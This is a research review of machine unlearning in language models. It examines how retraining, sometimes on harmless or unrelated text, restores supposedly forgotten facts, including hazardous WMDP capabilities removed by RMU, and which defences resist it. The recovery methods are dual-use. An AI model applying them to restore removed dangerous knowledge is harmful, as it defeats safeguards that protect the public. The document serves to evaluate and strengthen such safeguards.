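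Testing with a single learning rate can therefore make a weak method look strong. Deeb and Roger could not reproduce one method's reported resistance to retraining, and they note that a very similar method loses its protection when the tester chooses a better learning rate. Yang and colleagues searched over three rates, which is a fairer test in this respect than the single rate used for BLADE, although taking the highest score slightly exaggerates recovery.

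The effect of the training budget (the number of examples and steps) depends on whether the retraining data reveal the answers. In a true held-out test they don't, so a larger budget cannot teach the model the held-out facts or create a false recovery beyond what the control also gains. It may give suppressed facts more time to return, or it may damage them. When the data do reveal the answers, as they did for BLADE and the image models, the budget can decide the result. In Hsu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, testing after one epoch would have shown a large difference between the NegGrad+ model and the retrained one, but testing after 30 epochs might have shown none.

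Ha and colleagues' experiments show that the type of retraining also matters. Several unlearning methods that would have passed a test with one epoch of fine-tuning did not pass the test with prototypes. A failed attempt at recovery shows only that this attempt did not work with the settings used.

Zhang and colleagues set the budget by distance instead of time, limiting how far the weights could move during recovery. Their CIFAR-10 models had trained on one class with added protective noise, meant to stop networks from learning the images, and had then unlearned that class. Within the same limit, models unlearned with gradient ascent and with an influence-function method differed clearly from the retrained model in how well they came to recognise clean images of the class, but a model fine-tuned on the retain set did not. A distance limit makes it easier to compare methods that need different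 learning rates, though the same distance can mean a much larger change in one network than in another.

A tester can reduce these problems by giving the control the same range of learning rates and budgets as the unlearned model, and by reporting scores at several points during training. The tester also needs separate data for choosing the settings, because picking the best result on the test questions favors lucky runs. With 100 forgotten facts, the tester could retrain on 20, use another 20 to choose the learning rate and stopping point, and keep the last 60 for a single final test.

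## Retraining on harmless or unrelated data

A company might download a language model whose developer has made it forget a dangerous subject, then train it further on customer emails. If that training restores the model's knowledge of the subject, the unlearning has failed in ordinary use, without any attacker. Businesses that fine-tune models for customers have a similar problem, because they can reject training data about a forbidden subject but have no obvious reason to reject harmless text.

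Researchers call it benign relearning when forgotten material returns after training on data that does not contain it. The data may cover the same subject without the answers, cover a neighbouring subject, share only the sentence form of the forgotten text, or be unrelated to it. As in the held-out test, the tester looks for answers that the data could not have taught. Using unrelated data almost rules out new learning, but answers may still return because the training repaired the model's general ability to produce sensible text. Unlearning often damages that ability, and almost any text may restore it.

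### A name the text leaves out

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained Llama 2 on the Harry Potter novels, quiz questions and fan discussions, then made it forget them. They then deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from one of the novels and trained the unlearned model on the rest. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model had answered "Emily". After 400 steps of retraining it gave the correct answer, "Hermione Granger", but after 1,600 steps it answered "Dolores Umbridge", so testing a model only after long retraining can miss a recovery.

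The retraining text left out the name, so the name must still have been in the model's weights. But Llama 2 already contained information about Harry Potter from pretraining, so a version without the extra Harry Potter training would probably answer the question too. The experiment therefore shows that unlearning suppressed the name without removing it, but it doesn't show that the influence of this forget set survived.

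Tests on TOFU's invented authors avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues made the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten of these authors with gradient ascent, retrained it on questions that mention only one book by each author, and asked for the other titles. It named one of them in 40% of tests after 30 steps, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never trained on TOFU scored 0% at all three points after training on the same data. A model retrained from scratch without the ten authors would also have learned about the other 190, but that would hardly help it guess a title such as *Le Petit Sultan*.

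A simpler experiment suggests how a missing word can return. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to memorise lists of first names that included "Anthony Mark", then used gradient ascent to unlearn the lists until the model never produced the pair. They retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark", although the retraining data never included it. Gradient ascent had made both words less likely without removing the association between them. The pair returned in all 100 tests when the original lists had repeated it seven times, in 23 with three repetitions, and in none with one.

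They also varied the retraining text:

| Retraining text | Pair returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that retraining works better with related text. But the Japanese text contained the key word and worked no better than gibberish. The women's names worked better, although they didn't include the key word. Like the forgotten text, they were a list of English first names.

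### Text graded by subject

Much of the same team later built BLUR (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests with retraining text graded by how closely its subject matches the forgotten one. For Harry Potter, the closest text describes the character, and the middle level covers wizards and magic in general. For the WMDP subjects, the middle level is college biology. For a collection of facts about 200 famous people, the closest text is about films and celebrities, and the middle level is about popular car brands. The lowest level is always 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text.

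The table shows the results for gradient ascent. The score is the share of the wording in the original model's answer that reappears in the new answer.

| Forgotten subject | Unlearned | Close | Middle | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The ordering seems to support the view that the subject of the text matters most. The pattern is less clear for famous people, where text about cars worked almost as well as text about celebrities, and slightly better with NPO. BLUR also states that every kind of retraining raised the score, but for famous people the filler lowered it with all three unlearning methods tested.

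The closest Harry Potter text isn't entirely harmless either. It gives his date of birth, which one of the test questions asks for.

Another problem is that the datasets differ in size. BLUR trains for one pass through each, so a model takes more training steps on a larger dataset. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with equal numbers of steps and recorded the best score reached during training. Closely related text lost most of its advantage, and for Harry Potter even the filler restored about as much as the other texts. Using the best score makes recovery look larger for every dataset, so these results are more useful for comparing datasets than for judging how much knowledge returned.

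### Same author or same question

Yoon and colleagues suspected that sentence form explains benign relearning better than subject does. To measure the similarity of two sentences, they count the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. If this number is d, then

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

Identical sentences score 1. The measure ignores meaning, so two sentences about the same person can score low.

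They used TOFU to separate the effect of a question's form from that of its subject. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had to forget ten authors and was tested on questions that gave details such as birthplace and date of birth and asked for the author's full name. One retraining set contained all the other questions about the same authors. The other contained questions asking for the names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. The examples here are shortened.

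| Data | Example question | Average similarity to test |
|---|---|---|
| Test | What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City? | – |
| Same authors | In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | 0.23 |
| Same form | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei? | 0.45 |

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on data about the same authors restored none of the names, while a few steps on questions of the same form brought names back. The same-form questions also restored more names than the same-author data after unlearning with NPO and SCRUB, and after SCRUB they restored all the forgotten names. This is more surprising because only the same-author data contained the names the test asked for.

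Yoon and colleagues then took a model retrained without the ten authors and trained it further on both datasets. It scored 0% at every measurement, the last at 47 steps. The names that returned in the unlearned models therefore came from information those models had kept. The percentages are rough because the test covers only about ten names, but a model that had not been trained on these authors would not produce even one of the names by chance.

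The cause may be broader than syntax, because the same-form questions also ask for the same kind of fact, a name to match a birthplace and date. One could separate the effects of wording and fact type by asking for names in very different wording, or by using the same wording to ask for something else.

Two further experiments used knowledge from pretraining, but neither settles this. In one, Llama 2 was made to unlearn Harry Potter. Retraining it on text about him had little effect, even though the text contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Retraining it on questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, raised the scores to about the original level and sometimes above it. Recovered knowledge can't easily explain a score above the original, so some of the rise probably came from practice at answering short questions.

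In the other experiment, Yoon and colleagues took a passage from a biochemistry review and kept its sentences but replaced the key terms with unrelated words. Training on the altered text almost fully restored the answers to five questions about the passage. But the text still named the enzyme that the passage was about, so the replacements did not remove the subject completely.

### Forgetting how to begin the answer

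Yoon and colleagues think that unlearning mostly suppresses the repeated wording of the answers. Many answers in TOFU begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", so gradient ascent makes that phrase less likely in many examples, but each name only in its own example. They divided the model's average loss on the repeated wording by its average loss on the names. This ratio rose during unlearning, so the wording became unlikely faster than the names did.

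In a more direct test without retraining, the unlearned model supplied the right name about 90% of the time when given the opening of the correct answer. The model had largely lost the ability to begin the sentence, and retraining on other authors' names restored it. The same explanation may apply to "Anthony" and "Mark".

If so, a developer could improve unlearning by varying the wording. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each forgotten question in a different form, discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too alike, and used the rest for unlearning. Average similarity to the same-form questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, retraining no longer restored any names, and supplying the opening of the answer no longer worked either. Rewrites by the much smaller Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

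Unlearning with the varied questions also did less damage, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. Its average score on retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. But it gave correct answers about those authors an average probability of only 6%, so it had lost much of what it was supposed to keep. The main test also retrained the model on questions in the old form, whereas a customer's data might resemble one of the new forms, and the remedy might not work there.

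The speed of recovery varied with the unlearning method and the type of retraining. Models that had learned to refuse questions about the authors regained nearly all the names within a few steps, faster than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. Recovery was also faster with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, than with retraining that changed every weight. But the LoRA runs used a learning rate 50 times higher, and Yoon and colleagues tried only one rate for each type of training.

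### Ten unrelated examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could recover most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU was meant to remove. Ten examples on other subjects can't teach a model a whole field of knowledge, so most of the hazardous knowledge must have remained in the weights.

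Repair of general damage is also unlikely to explain the recovery, because this kind of unlearning causes little general damage. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a method closely related to RMU on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. Accuracy on WMDP's biology and computer-security questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

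The way RMU works may explain why so little training can undo it. For text about a forgotten subject, RMU trains the model to lower

‖h − c · u‖²

where h is the model's internal activation at one layer, u is a randomly chosen direction and c sets how far to push. The direction stays the same for every forgotten text. Dang and colleagues replaced it with a direction associated with truthful answers, and accuracy on the hazardous questions still fell to 28.2%, while the model did better on a test of truthfulness. They also argue that drawing a new random direction at every step would leave the activations close to the original ones.

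These results suggest that the method hides many facts behind one shared change, so retraining might need to reverse only that change to restore them all. Łucki and colleagues also recovered most of the capabilities by removing specific directions from the activations, which fits this explanation. It remains a hypothesis, because neither result shows what retraining on the ten examples changed in the model.

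How weak RMU appears depends on the test. Hu and colleagues found that an RMU model easily regained the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences about the forgotten subject. A model may retain enough information to pick the right option from four without being able to write the answer. Recovery was much more effective when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

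### Recovery from a complete collapse

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared kinds of retraining data in one experiment. They used gradient ascent to train Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.90% to 0%, and retraining on the forgotten data brought it back to 78.21%. Other attempts at recovery, such as rewording the input or putting five forgotten examples in the prompt, left accuracy at 0.03% or below.

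They then varied the type and amount of data. The table gives accuracy on the forget set, with the amount of data expressed as a share of the forget set's size. The last entry in the second column differs slightly from 78.21% and probably comes from a separate run.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
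| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

Retraining on the forgotten data restored accuracy much faster, but with enough training, even unrelated text restored most of it. Xu and colleagues take such recoveries as evidence that unlearning suppressed the information without erasing it.

Here, though, general repair is a serious alternative explanation. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same unlearning had cut accuracy on retained text from 65.5% to 6.2% and on school mathematics problems from 39.6% to 0%, so the model had lost far more than the forget set. Retraining it on the forgotten abstracts and code evidently repaired the model as a whole, because its mathematics score returned to 39.9% even though that data was not school mathematics.

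Accuracy on abstracts and code appears to measure how often the model predicts the next piece of text correctly. A model never trained on these documents would still predict much of them, because it was trained on other English text and code. If such a model scored 70%, the 65.66% after training on unrelated text would not be evidence that the unlearned model had retained the documents. Xu and colleagues do not report a score for such a model.

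### Measuring the change inside the model

Accuracy of nearly zero can mean that a model is temporarily unable to answer or that it is damaged beyond repair. Xu and colleagues looked for measures that would distinguish the two before any retraining. They compared activations in the original and unlearned models on the same inputs:

- Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the original model's activations vary most. One measure compares the main direction before and after unlearning, and another tracks how far the average activation has moved.
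- Centred kernel alignment compares which inputs each model treats as similar. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same pattern.
- Fisher information estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter.

They summarise the movement in one number, the mean PCA distance. If the average activation in layer i moves by aᵢ along the main direction and by bᵢ along the next one, then for a model with L layers

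distance = (1/L) · Σ √(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

In Yi-6B, this distance predicted recovery well. After 100 requests at a learning rate of 0.000005, it was about 12, and retraining on the forget set restored accuracy to 80%. At a learning rate of 0.00003, it was about 133, and the same retraining restored accuracy to only 2.1%. Accuracy before retraining was below 10% in both cases, so it would have been little help in predicting the difference.

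The same threshold doesn't work for every model. Qwen3-14B recovered from a distance of about 40, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to recover from about 34. The distance also rises when unlearning damages the model generally, and it was nearly as large on retained text as on forgotten text. A retrained model would differ from the original too, and without measuring that distance, a tester can't tell how much change to expect.

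### Why the studies disagree about unrelated text

The results for unrelated text range from a slight loss to an almost complete recovery:

| Study | Model | Unlearning method | Before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Name lists unlearned | 0% | 9% |
| BLUR, WMDP | Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| BLUR, famous people | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.16 |
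| Xu and colleagues | Yi-6B | Gradient ascent | 0% | 65.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Yi-6B | WAGLE | 27.8% | 31.5% |

The scores measure different things, so only the direction and rough size of each change are comparable. WAGLE limits unlearning to the parameters that most influence the forgotten data. Xu and colleagues combined it with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

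The amount of retraining could explain much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues would have found no recovery from unrelated text after gradient ascent if they had stopped retraining at a tenth of the forget set's size. BLUR used 20 paragraphs of filler. Yet ten examples were enough for recovery in RMU models, so the amount needed must depend heavily on how unlearning changed the model. A single shared change may take very little training to reverse, while a collapsed model has to regain its general ability first.

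The two Yi-6B results also suggest that recovery depends on the state of the model after unlearning. Gradient ascent had left the model unable to predict almost anything, so retraining had a lot to repair. After WAGLE, the model still scored 51.4% on retained text, down from 65.5%, and retraining raised that score by only about two points and the forget-set score by about four. The method may not explain the whole difference, because the two runs also used different learning rates (0.000006 for gradient ascent and 0.00004 for WAGLE) and different numbers of requests (100 and 50). Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, since these WAGLE tests did not retrain the model on the forget set itself.

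The learning rate matters in unlearning as well as in retraining. A high enough rate can make forgetting permanent by ruining the model, as it did in Yi-6B at 0.00003. Retraining rates in these studies range from 0.000002 when every weight is updated to 0.0002 for LoRA. No study tried the whole range on every model, so differences in rate could explain some of the disagreement.

The effect of model choice is harder to assess because the model usually changed together with the method or the data. Xu and colleagues, however, repeated the WAGLE test with unrelated text on two other models, and forget accuracy rose by only five points on Qwen3-8B-Base and seven on Llama-3-8B. Small recoveries after WAGLE are therefore not limited to Yi-6B.

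"Unrelated" is also imprecise. Car advertisements and celebrity biographies have different subjects, but both are fluent English about well-known names. Latin filler text differs from the forgotten material in both subject and language. If sentence form matters as much as Yoon and colleagues think, retraining on two datasets whose subjects are equally distant from the forgotten material could have very different effects.

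### Giving a retrained model the same harmless data

A control experiment that gives a retrained model the same harmless data would settle most of these questions. Yoon and colleagues ran this control on TOFU, and the retrained model scored 0%, which makes their result the clearest evidence of benign relearning here. Hu and colleagues came close with a Phi-1.5 model that had never trained on TOFU, but they report no such control for their WMDP tests. In those tests, another model rated Zephyr's answers 1.27 out of 10 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after further training on general public information. Without a control, nobody can tell how much of that rise was recovered knowledge and how much was a return to readable sentences.

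BLUR considers it impractical to compare an unlearned large language model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten, which is usually true of knowledge from pretraining. Such retraining takes little compute for invented facts like TOFU's, and Yoon and colleagues could use a retrained TOFU model that others had published. BLUR leaves TOFU out of its own tests of brief retraining, citing the difficulty of grading how closely other text relates to invented facts.

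A model retrained without the forgotten facts is not quite an adequate comparison for a badly damaged unlearned model, because it has no damage to repair. A tester could also apply the unlearning method to the retrained model and then train it on the harmless data. If its score rose as much as the unlearned model's, the rise would come from repairing damage. If only the model that once knew the facts could answer again, the facts would have survived unlearning.

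## Where the traces sit in the network and what removes them

Suppose that ten neurons in a network each add 1 to the score of the answer "Paris". An unlearning method can reduce that score to zero by weakening those ten neurons or by training ten other neurons to subtract 1 each. The output is the same either way, but in the second case the original ten neurons still support the answer, and later training that disturbs the subtracting neurons will bring "Paris" back. Most unlearning objectives measure only the output, so they don't favor weakening the original neurons over offsetting them.

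### Equal outputs from unequal networks

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, set up a case in which unlearning succeeds almost perfectly by the usual standard. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone to serve as the retrained model. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until their probabilities hardly differed.

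Next they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, and it was faster at every learning rate they tried. As a control, they had also taught a network with random weights to copy the English-only model, and this copy learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They found the same pattern in models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

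The two copies had almost the same outputs before the Korean training, so the difference must come from their weights. Neither copy was damaged, so repair of general damage can't explain it. Both would have met Zhu and colleagues' definition of complete backdoor unlearning, which requires only the same outputs as a clean model. The size of the gap may differ in other cases, since these models were tiny and a whole language is much more to forget than a list of facts.

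### Neurons that work against the answer

Yang and colleagues looked for the subtracting neurons directly. Let h be a neuron's activation and P the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They define the neuron's influence on that answer as

A = h · ∂P/∂h

A neuron with a positive value makes the answer more likely, and one with a negative value makes it less likely. For each neuron, the researchers measured how much positive influence unlearning had removed and how much negative influence it had added. With most methods, the neurons that changed most gained more negative influence than they lost positive influence. The added negative influence appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier words the model draws on.

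Yang and colleagues then measured how much retraining on a tenth of the forget set changed each neuron's influence. The correlation between influence before and after retraining was 0.73 for the gradient ascent model, which regained many of the celebrity facts, and 0.87 for the NPO model, which regained few. It was 0.99 for the model unlearned with their own method, SSIUU.

Part of the apparent opposition may come from the measure. When a model chooses between two options, ∂P/∂h contains the factor P(1 − P), which is very small when the model is nearly certain. If unlearning lowers P from 99% to 33%, this factor becomes about 22 times larger, and every positive or negative influence grows with it, even if no neuron has changed its role. Yang and colleagues found that positive influences also rose after gradient difference. They call this surprising and explain it as competition between neurons.

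The factor is probably not the whole explanation, because SSIUU stopped at the same accuracy with much less growth in negative influence. But SSIUU trains the model to keep this measure steady, so the comparison is not an independent check. Measuring influence on the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), would remove the factor. A more direct test would be to switch off the suspected neurons and see whether the answer returns.

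### Paths through the space of weights

Min and colleagues mixed the weights of backdoored and cleaned models to see how soon the backdoor came back. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, mixed the weights of original and unlearned language models in the same way. Going from the original model to the unlearned one, the mixtures behaved much like the original for a long stretch, and then forgetting set in over a short one.

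On MUSE, a test that uses news articles and books, mixtures closer to the unlearned model first lost the ability to repeat the forgotten text word for word, and then the ability to answer questions about it. Cheng and Amiri describe this as "suppress first, unlearn later". It fits the idea that light unlearning hides knowledge, but a mixture of two models is not a stage of training, so the order during unlearning could be different.

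Cheng and Amiri also looked for paths between pairs of unlearned models. Two models have "mode connectivity" if a path joins them along which performance never suddenly gets worse. For unlearning, the error must stay low on the retain set and high on the forget set along the whole path. They often found such paths, usually curved, between models that differed only in their random seed.

With RMU on the news articles, models along the same path had nearly the same scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge, but a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100. A developer who chose among these models by the first two scores alone could easily pick one that leaks.

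Most unlearned models had no smooth straight path to the retrained model, although NPO did on TOFU. Cheng and Amiri infer that most methods make a model forget by a different mechanism from retraining. The comparison needs a baseline of two separately retrained models, because they may not have a smooth straight path between them either.

### TRIAGE and eleven unlearned models

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tried to describe what unlearning has done to a model without retraining it. Their main measure, CoFi, starts with the gradient of the model's loss on a collection of text. They square the gradient for each parameter and average it over the collection, which gives a list F of how sensitive the loss is to each parameter. If F′ is the same list after unlearning, then

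CoFi shift = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

They calculate the shift for the forgotten material, for related material that the model should keep, and for general text. A method that removes only its target should cause a large shift for the forgotten material and small shifts for the other two.

They then retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the WMDP forget collection. The table groups the models by the size of their shifts. The points lost are estimates calculated from the published percentage falls, assuming the gradient ascent model scored 25%, the score expected from guessing.

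| Models | Shift, hazardous text | Shift, general text | Points lost | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | about 0 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5–30 | 5.9–30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 31–33 | 0–1.2 |

Across all eleven models, a larger shift on hazardous text went with a larger recovery (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030). Without the last group, the correlation is 0.68, but with only eight models the p-value rises to 0.062.

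The correlation is easy to over-interpret because the sample is small and the models had lost different amounts of accuracy to begin with. The models in the first group had forgotten almost nothing, so they had little to regain. RMU lost about 27 points and regained 27.4, and Adaptive RMU, a close variant, lost about 30 and regained 30.2. DPO had the largest shift in its group but had lost only about 5 points, so it could not have regained much. The share of lost accuracy that returned would measure recovery better than the number of points regained.

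Gradient ascent had ruined the models in the last group, raising their perplexity on general text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) about a thousandfold. These models regained almost nothing, which could be mistaken for resistance. Detecting this kind of failure from the large shift on general text may be TRIAGE's most practical use, though a tester could also find it by asking the model a few ordinary questions.

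All eleven models came from training LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights untouched, so near-complete recovery is perhaps unsurprising. The results also depend on the model, as RMU caused a shift of several percent on Llama-3.1-8B but almost none on Qwen3-32B. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that a large shift does not prove removal.

### Restraining the suppressing neurons

If unlearning hides knowledge behind new opposition, a developer can penalise the opposition. SSIUU does this by minimising

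(unlearning loss) + λ · Σ ‖A(previous step) − A(current step)‖

The sum covers the neurons with negative influence for every forgotten question. Because the penalty discourages changes in these influences, the model has to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening the neurons that support it. Yang and colleagues used gradient difference as the unlearning loss. Calculating every influence at every step would be slow, so they approximated the influences by multiplying each parameter by its gradient.

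SSIUU held up well when the models were retrained on a few of the forgotten questions about celebrities. The models were also retrained on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. On Llama 3.2, this raised the score on forgotten facts to 33% for gradient difference and 13% for SSIUU, though guessing could explain both figures. On Qwen 2.5, gradient ascent reached 64%, well above guessing, and SSIUU again reached 13%.

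The penalty did little harm to Llama's general performance, lowering its average on five tests from 57.4 to 56.3. Its score on retained facts fell from 89.2 to 84.7, compared with 81.0 under gradient difference alone. But the retraining used at most about ten forgotten questions or 1,000 harmless examples, so it's unclear whether SSIUU would withstand a determined attempt to recover the forgotten knowledge.

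### Moving the weights farther from the original

Siddiqui and colleagues looked at the distance between the original and unlearned weights. They made ResNet-18 classifiers forget 500 atypical CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, which a model can label only if it has seen them. After further training on the retain set, many unlearned models again classified nearly all of these images correctly. The retrained model classified about half of them correctly and did not improve with further training.

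With typical images, the unlearned models behaved much like the retrained one. A forget set picked at random will contain mostly typical images, so a test that uses one may miss the problem.

A large distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to relearning, as did a barrier on the straight line between them, meaning that mixtures of the two models perform badly. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore added terms to the unlearning objective that push the weights away from the original. They tested the resulting models by training them for ten epochs on the retain set with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images mixed in. These models were much more resistant than those from SCRUB, which works on outputs, or from circuit breaking, which works on internal activations.

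Moving the weights far from the original ones, or putting a barrier between the two, doesn't guarantee removal. Reordering a network's hidden neurons, together with their connections, can do both without changing its outputs, and the network would relearn at exactly the same speed. Distance is a useful sign only if the method has changed what the network computes. Path-Aware Minimization and OrthoPurify avoid the problem to some extent because they base the direction of the weight change on the backdoor.

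Unlearning took considerable computation. Siddiqui and colleagues ran it for 100 epochs, a third of the 300 used for the original training. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed a tenth of the original training.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) extends the idea by repeatedly mixing the current weights with randomly chosen ones. If each round cuts the original weights' contribution by 10%, about 12% of it remains after 20 rounds. With enough rounds, the weights resemble those of an untrained network. Too much mixing would also erase knowledge the model should keep, so the method has to balance mixing against its other objectives.

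### Rehearsed attacks and flat regions

A developer can also train the model to resist retraining. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, starts from an unlearned model and simulates an attacker who fine-tunes it. It then adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions about the forgotten material would still be uncertain after that fine-tuning. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's internal activations close to their earlier values to prevent a collapse.

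TAR has not done well in later tests. Siddiqui and colleagues applied it to image classifiers already treated with SCRUB, circuit breaking or one of their own methods, and it added no resistance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided against using it because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate. They cite earlier findings that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made language models less fluent.

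Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) replaces the simulated attacker with a simpler opponent. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to language models. If W stands for the weights and v for a small change to them, the method looks for

min over W of { max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of forget-loss(W + v) + λ · retain-loss(W) }

where the forget-loss is low when the model has forgotten. Each training step finds the nearby weights at which forgetting is worst and improves forgetting there. The model should end up in a flat region, where small changes to the weights leave it equally forgetful. This takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary unlearning, because each step needs a second gradient.

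Fan and colleagues report that SAM made unlearning significantly more robust to relearning and to prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses the same principle to remove hallucinations from models that handle both images and text.

SAM's protection wore off under longer retraining. Lee and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forgotten language or arithmetic for either 40 or 500 steps, and the models unlearned with SAM regained much more of it after 500. The same happened with RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal activations for harmful text. SAM probably failed because it protects only weights within a distance ρ of the unlearned model's, and long retraining can move them well beyond that. SAM also failed to stop re-poisoning in Min and colleagues' image classifiers.

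Cheng and Amiri looked for flat regions by averaging model weights. They took two models unlearned with NPO, found a low-loss path between them, and averaged the weights of both ends and three points along the path. After further training on Wikipedia text, the averaged model retained its unlearning better than an ordinary NPO model did. Averaging also lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 24.1% to 21.5%, which they count as an improvement, but each question has four options, so both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing.

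### Noise that helps on one test and hurts on another

Flatness can also work against forgetting, as a method called random noise augmentation (RNA) shows. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, designed it for a different problem, which is that an unlearned model often gets an ordinary question wrong if the question mentions a forgotten term. They took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option per question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget collection. The right answer stayed the same, but many unlearned models no longer chose it.

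Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, because the method has in effect trained the model to break down when certain words appear, wherever they appear. During unlearning, the model normally learns to match the original model's activations or outputs on retained text. RNA adds a little random noise to the original model's activations at one layer, which is meant to make the unlearned model less sensitive to the disturbance these trigger words cause, and it requires almost no extra computation.

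The table gives the accuracy of Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 54.4% on the hazardous questions and 59.8% on the altered exam.

| Method | Hazardous, without RNA | With RNA | Altered exam, without RNA | With RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.2% | 29.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 30.0% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO | 26.2% | 28.8% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 25.9% | 29.2% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

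RNA clearly helps with the problem it was made for, most of all with DPO. The theory behind it is weaker. Dang and colleagues say that RNA cancels the effect of a forgotten term "with high probability", but their theorem puts that probability at

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(x)

where x is a positive number that depends on the sizes of the noise and the disturbance. The arctangent of a positive number is positive, so the probability is always below one half.

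They then retrained the models on between 5 and 1,000 samples from the forget set. The models unlearned with RNA appeared to relearn faster than those unlearned without it. Their explanation is that RNA smooths the loss around retained text, and that a smoother loss lets training make more progress from fewer samples. This is an analogy with earlier theory, and they have not tested it. The experiment also doesn't show whether harmless text would restore the knowledge sooner, since all the samples came from the forget set.

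SAM and RNA are both meant to make the model smoother, SAM so that it stays forgetful when its weights change, and RNA so that its ordinary answers stay stable when its activations change. Nothing in RNA's objective makes the forgotten knowledge harder to reach. RURK, which adds its noise to the forgotten images instead, did make models slow to relearn.

In the same experiment, retraining on computer-security text alone also restored the models' accuracy on hazardous biology, and retraining on biology text restored their accuracy on computer security. Because neither subject teaches much about the other, this fits the idea that unlearning hides many facts through one shared change.

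### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh network

In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, a network with random starting weights copied the English-only model without picking up any hidden Korean. They reasoned that an unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead, since a developer has no retrained model to copy. In their procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a fresh network to match the unlearned model's output probabilities. The student learns only from these outputs and has no access to any knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights.

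The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The benefit depends heavily on the teacher, because a student also copies its mistakes. In the arithmetic test, the teacher unlearned with RMU got only 62% of the addition and subtraction right and still solved 6.8% of the problems it was supposed to forget. Distillation helped less there than with better teachers.

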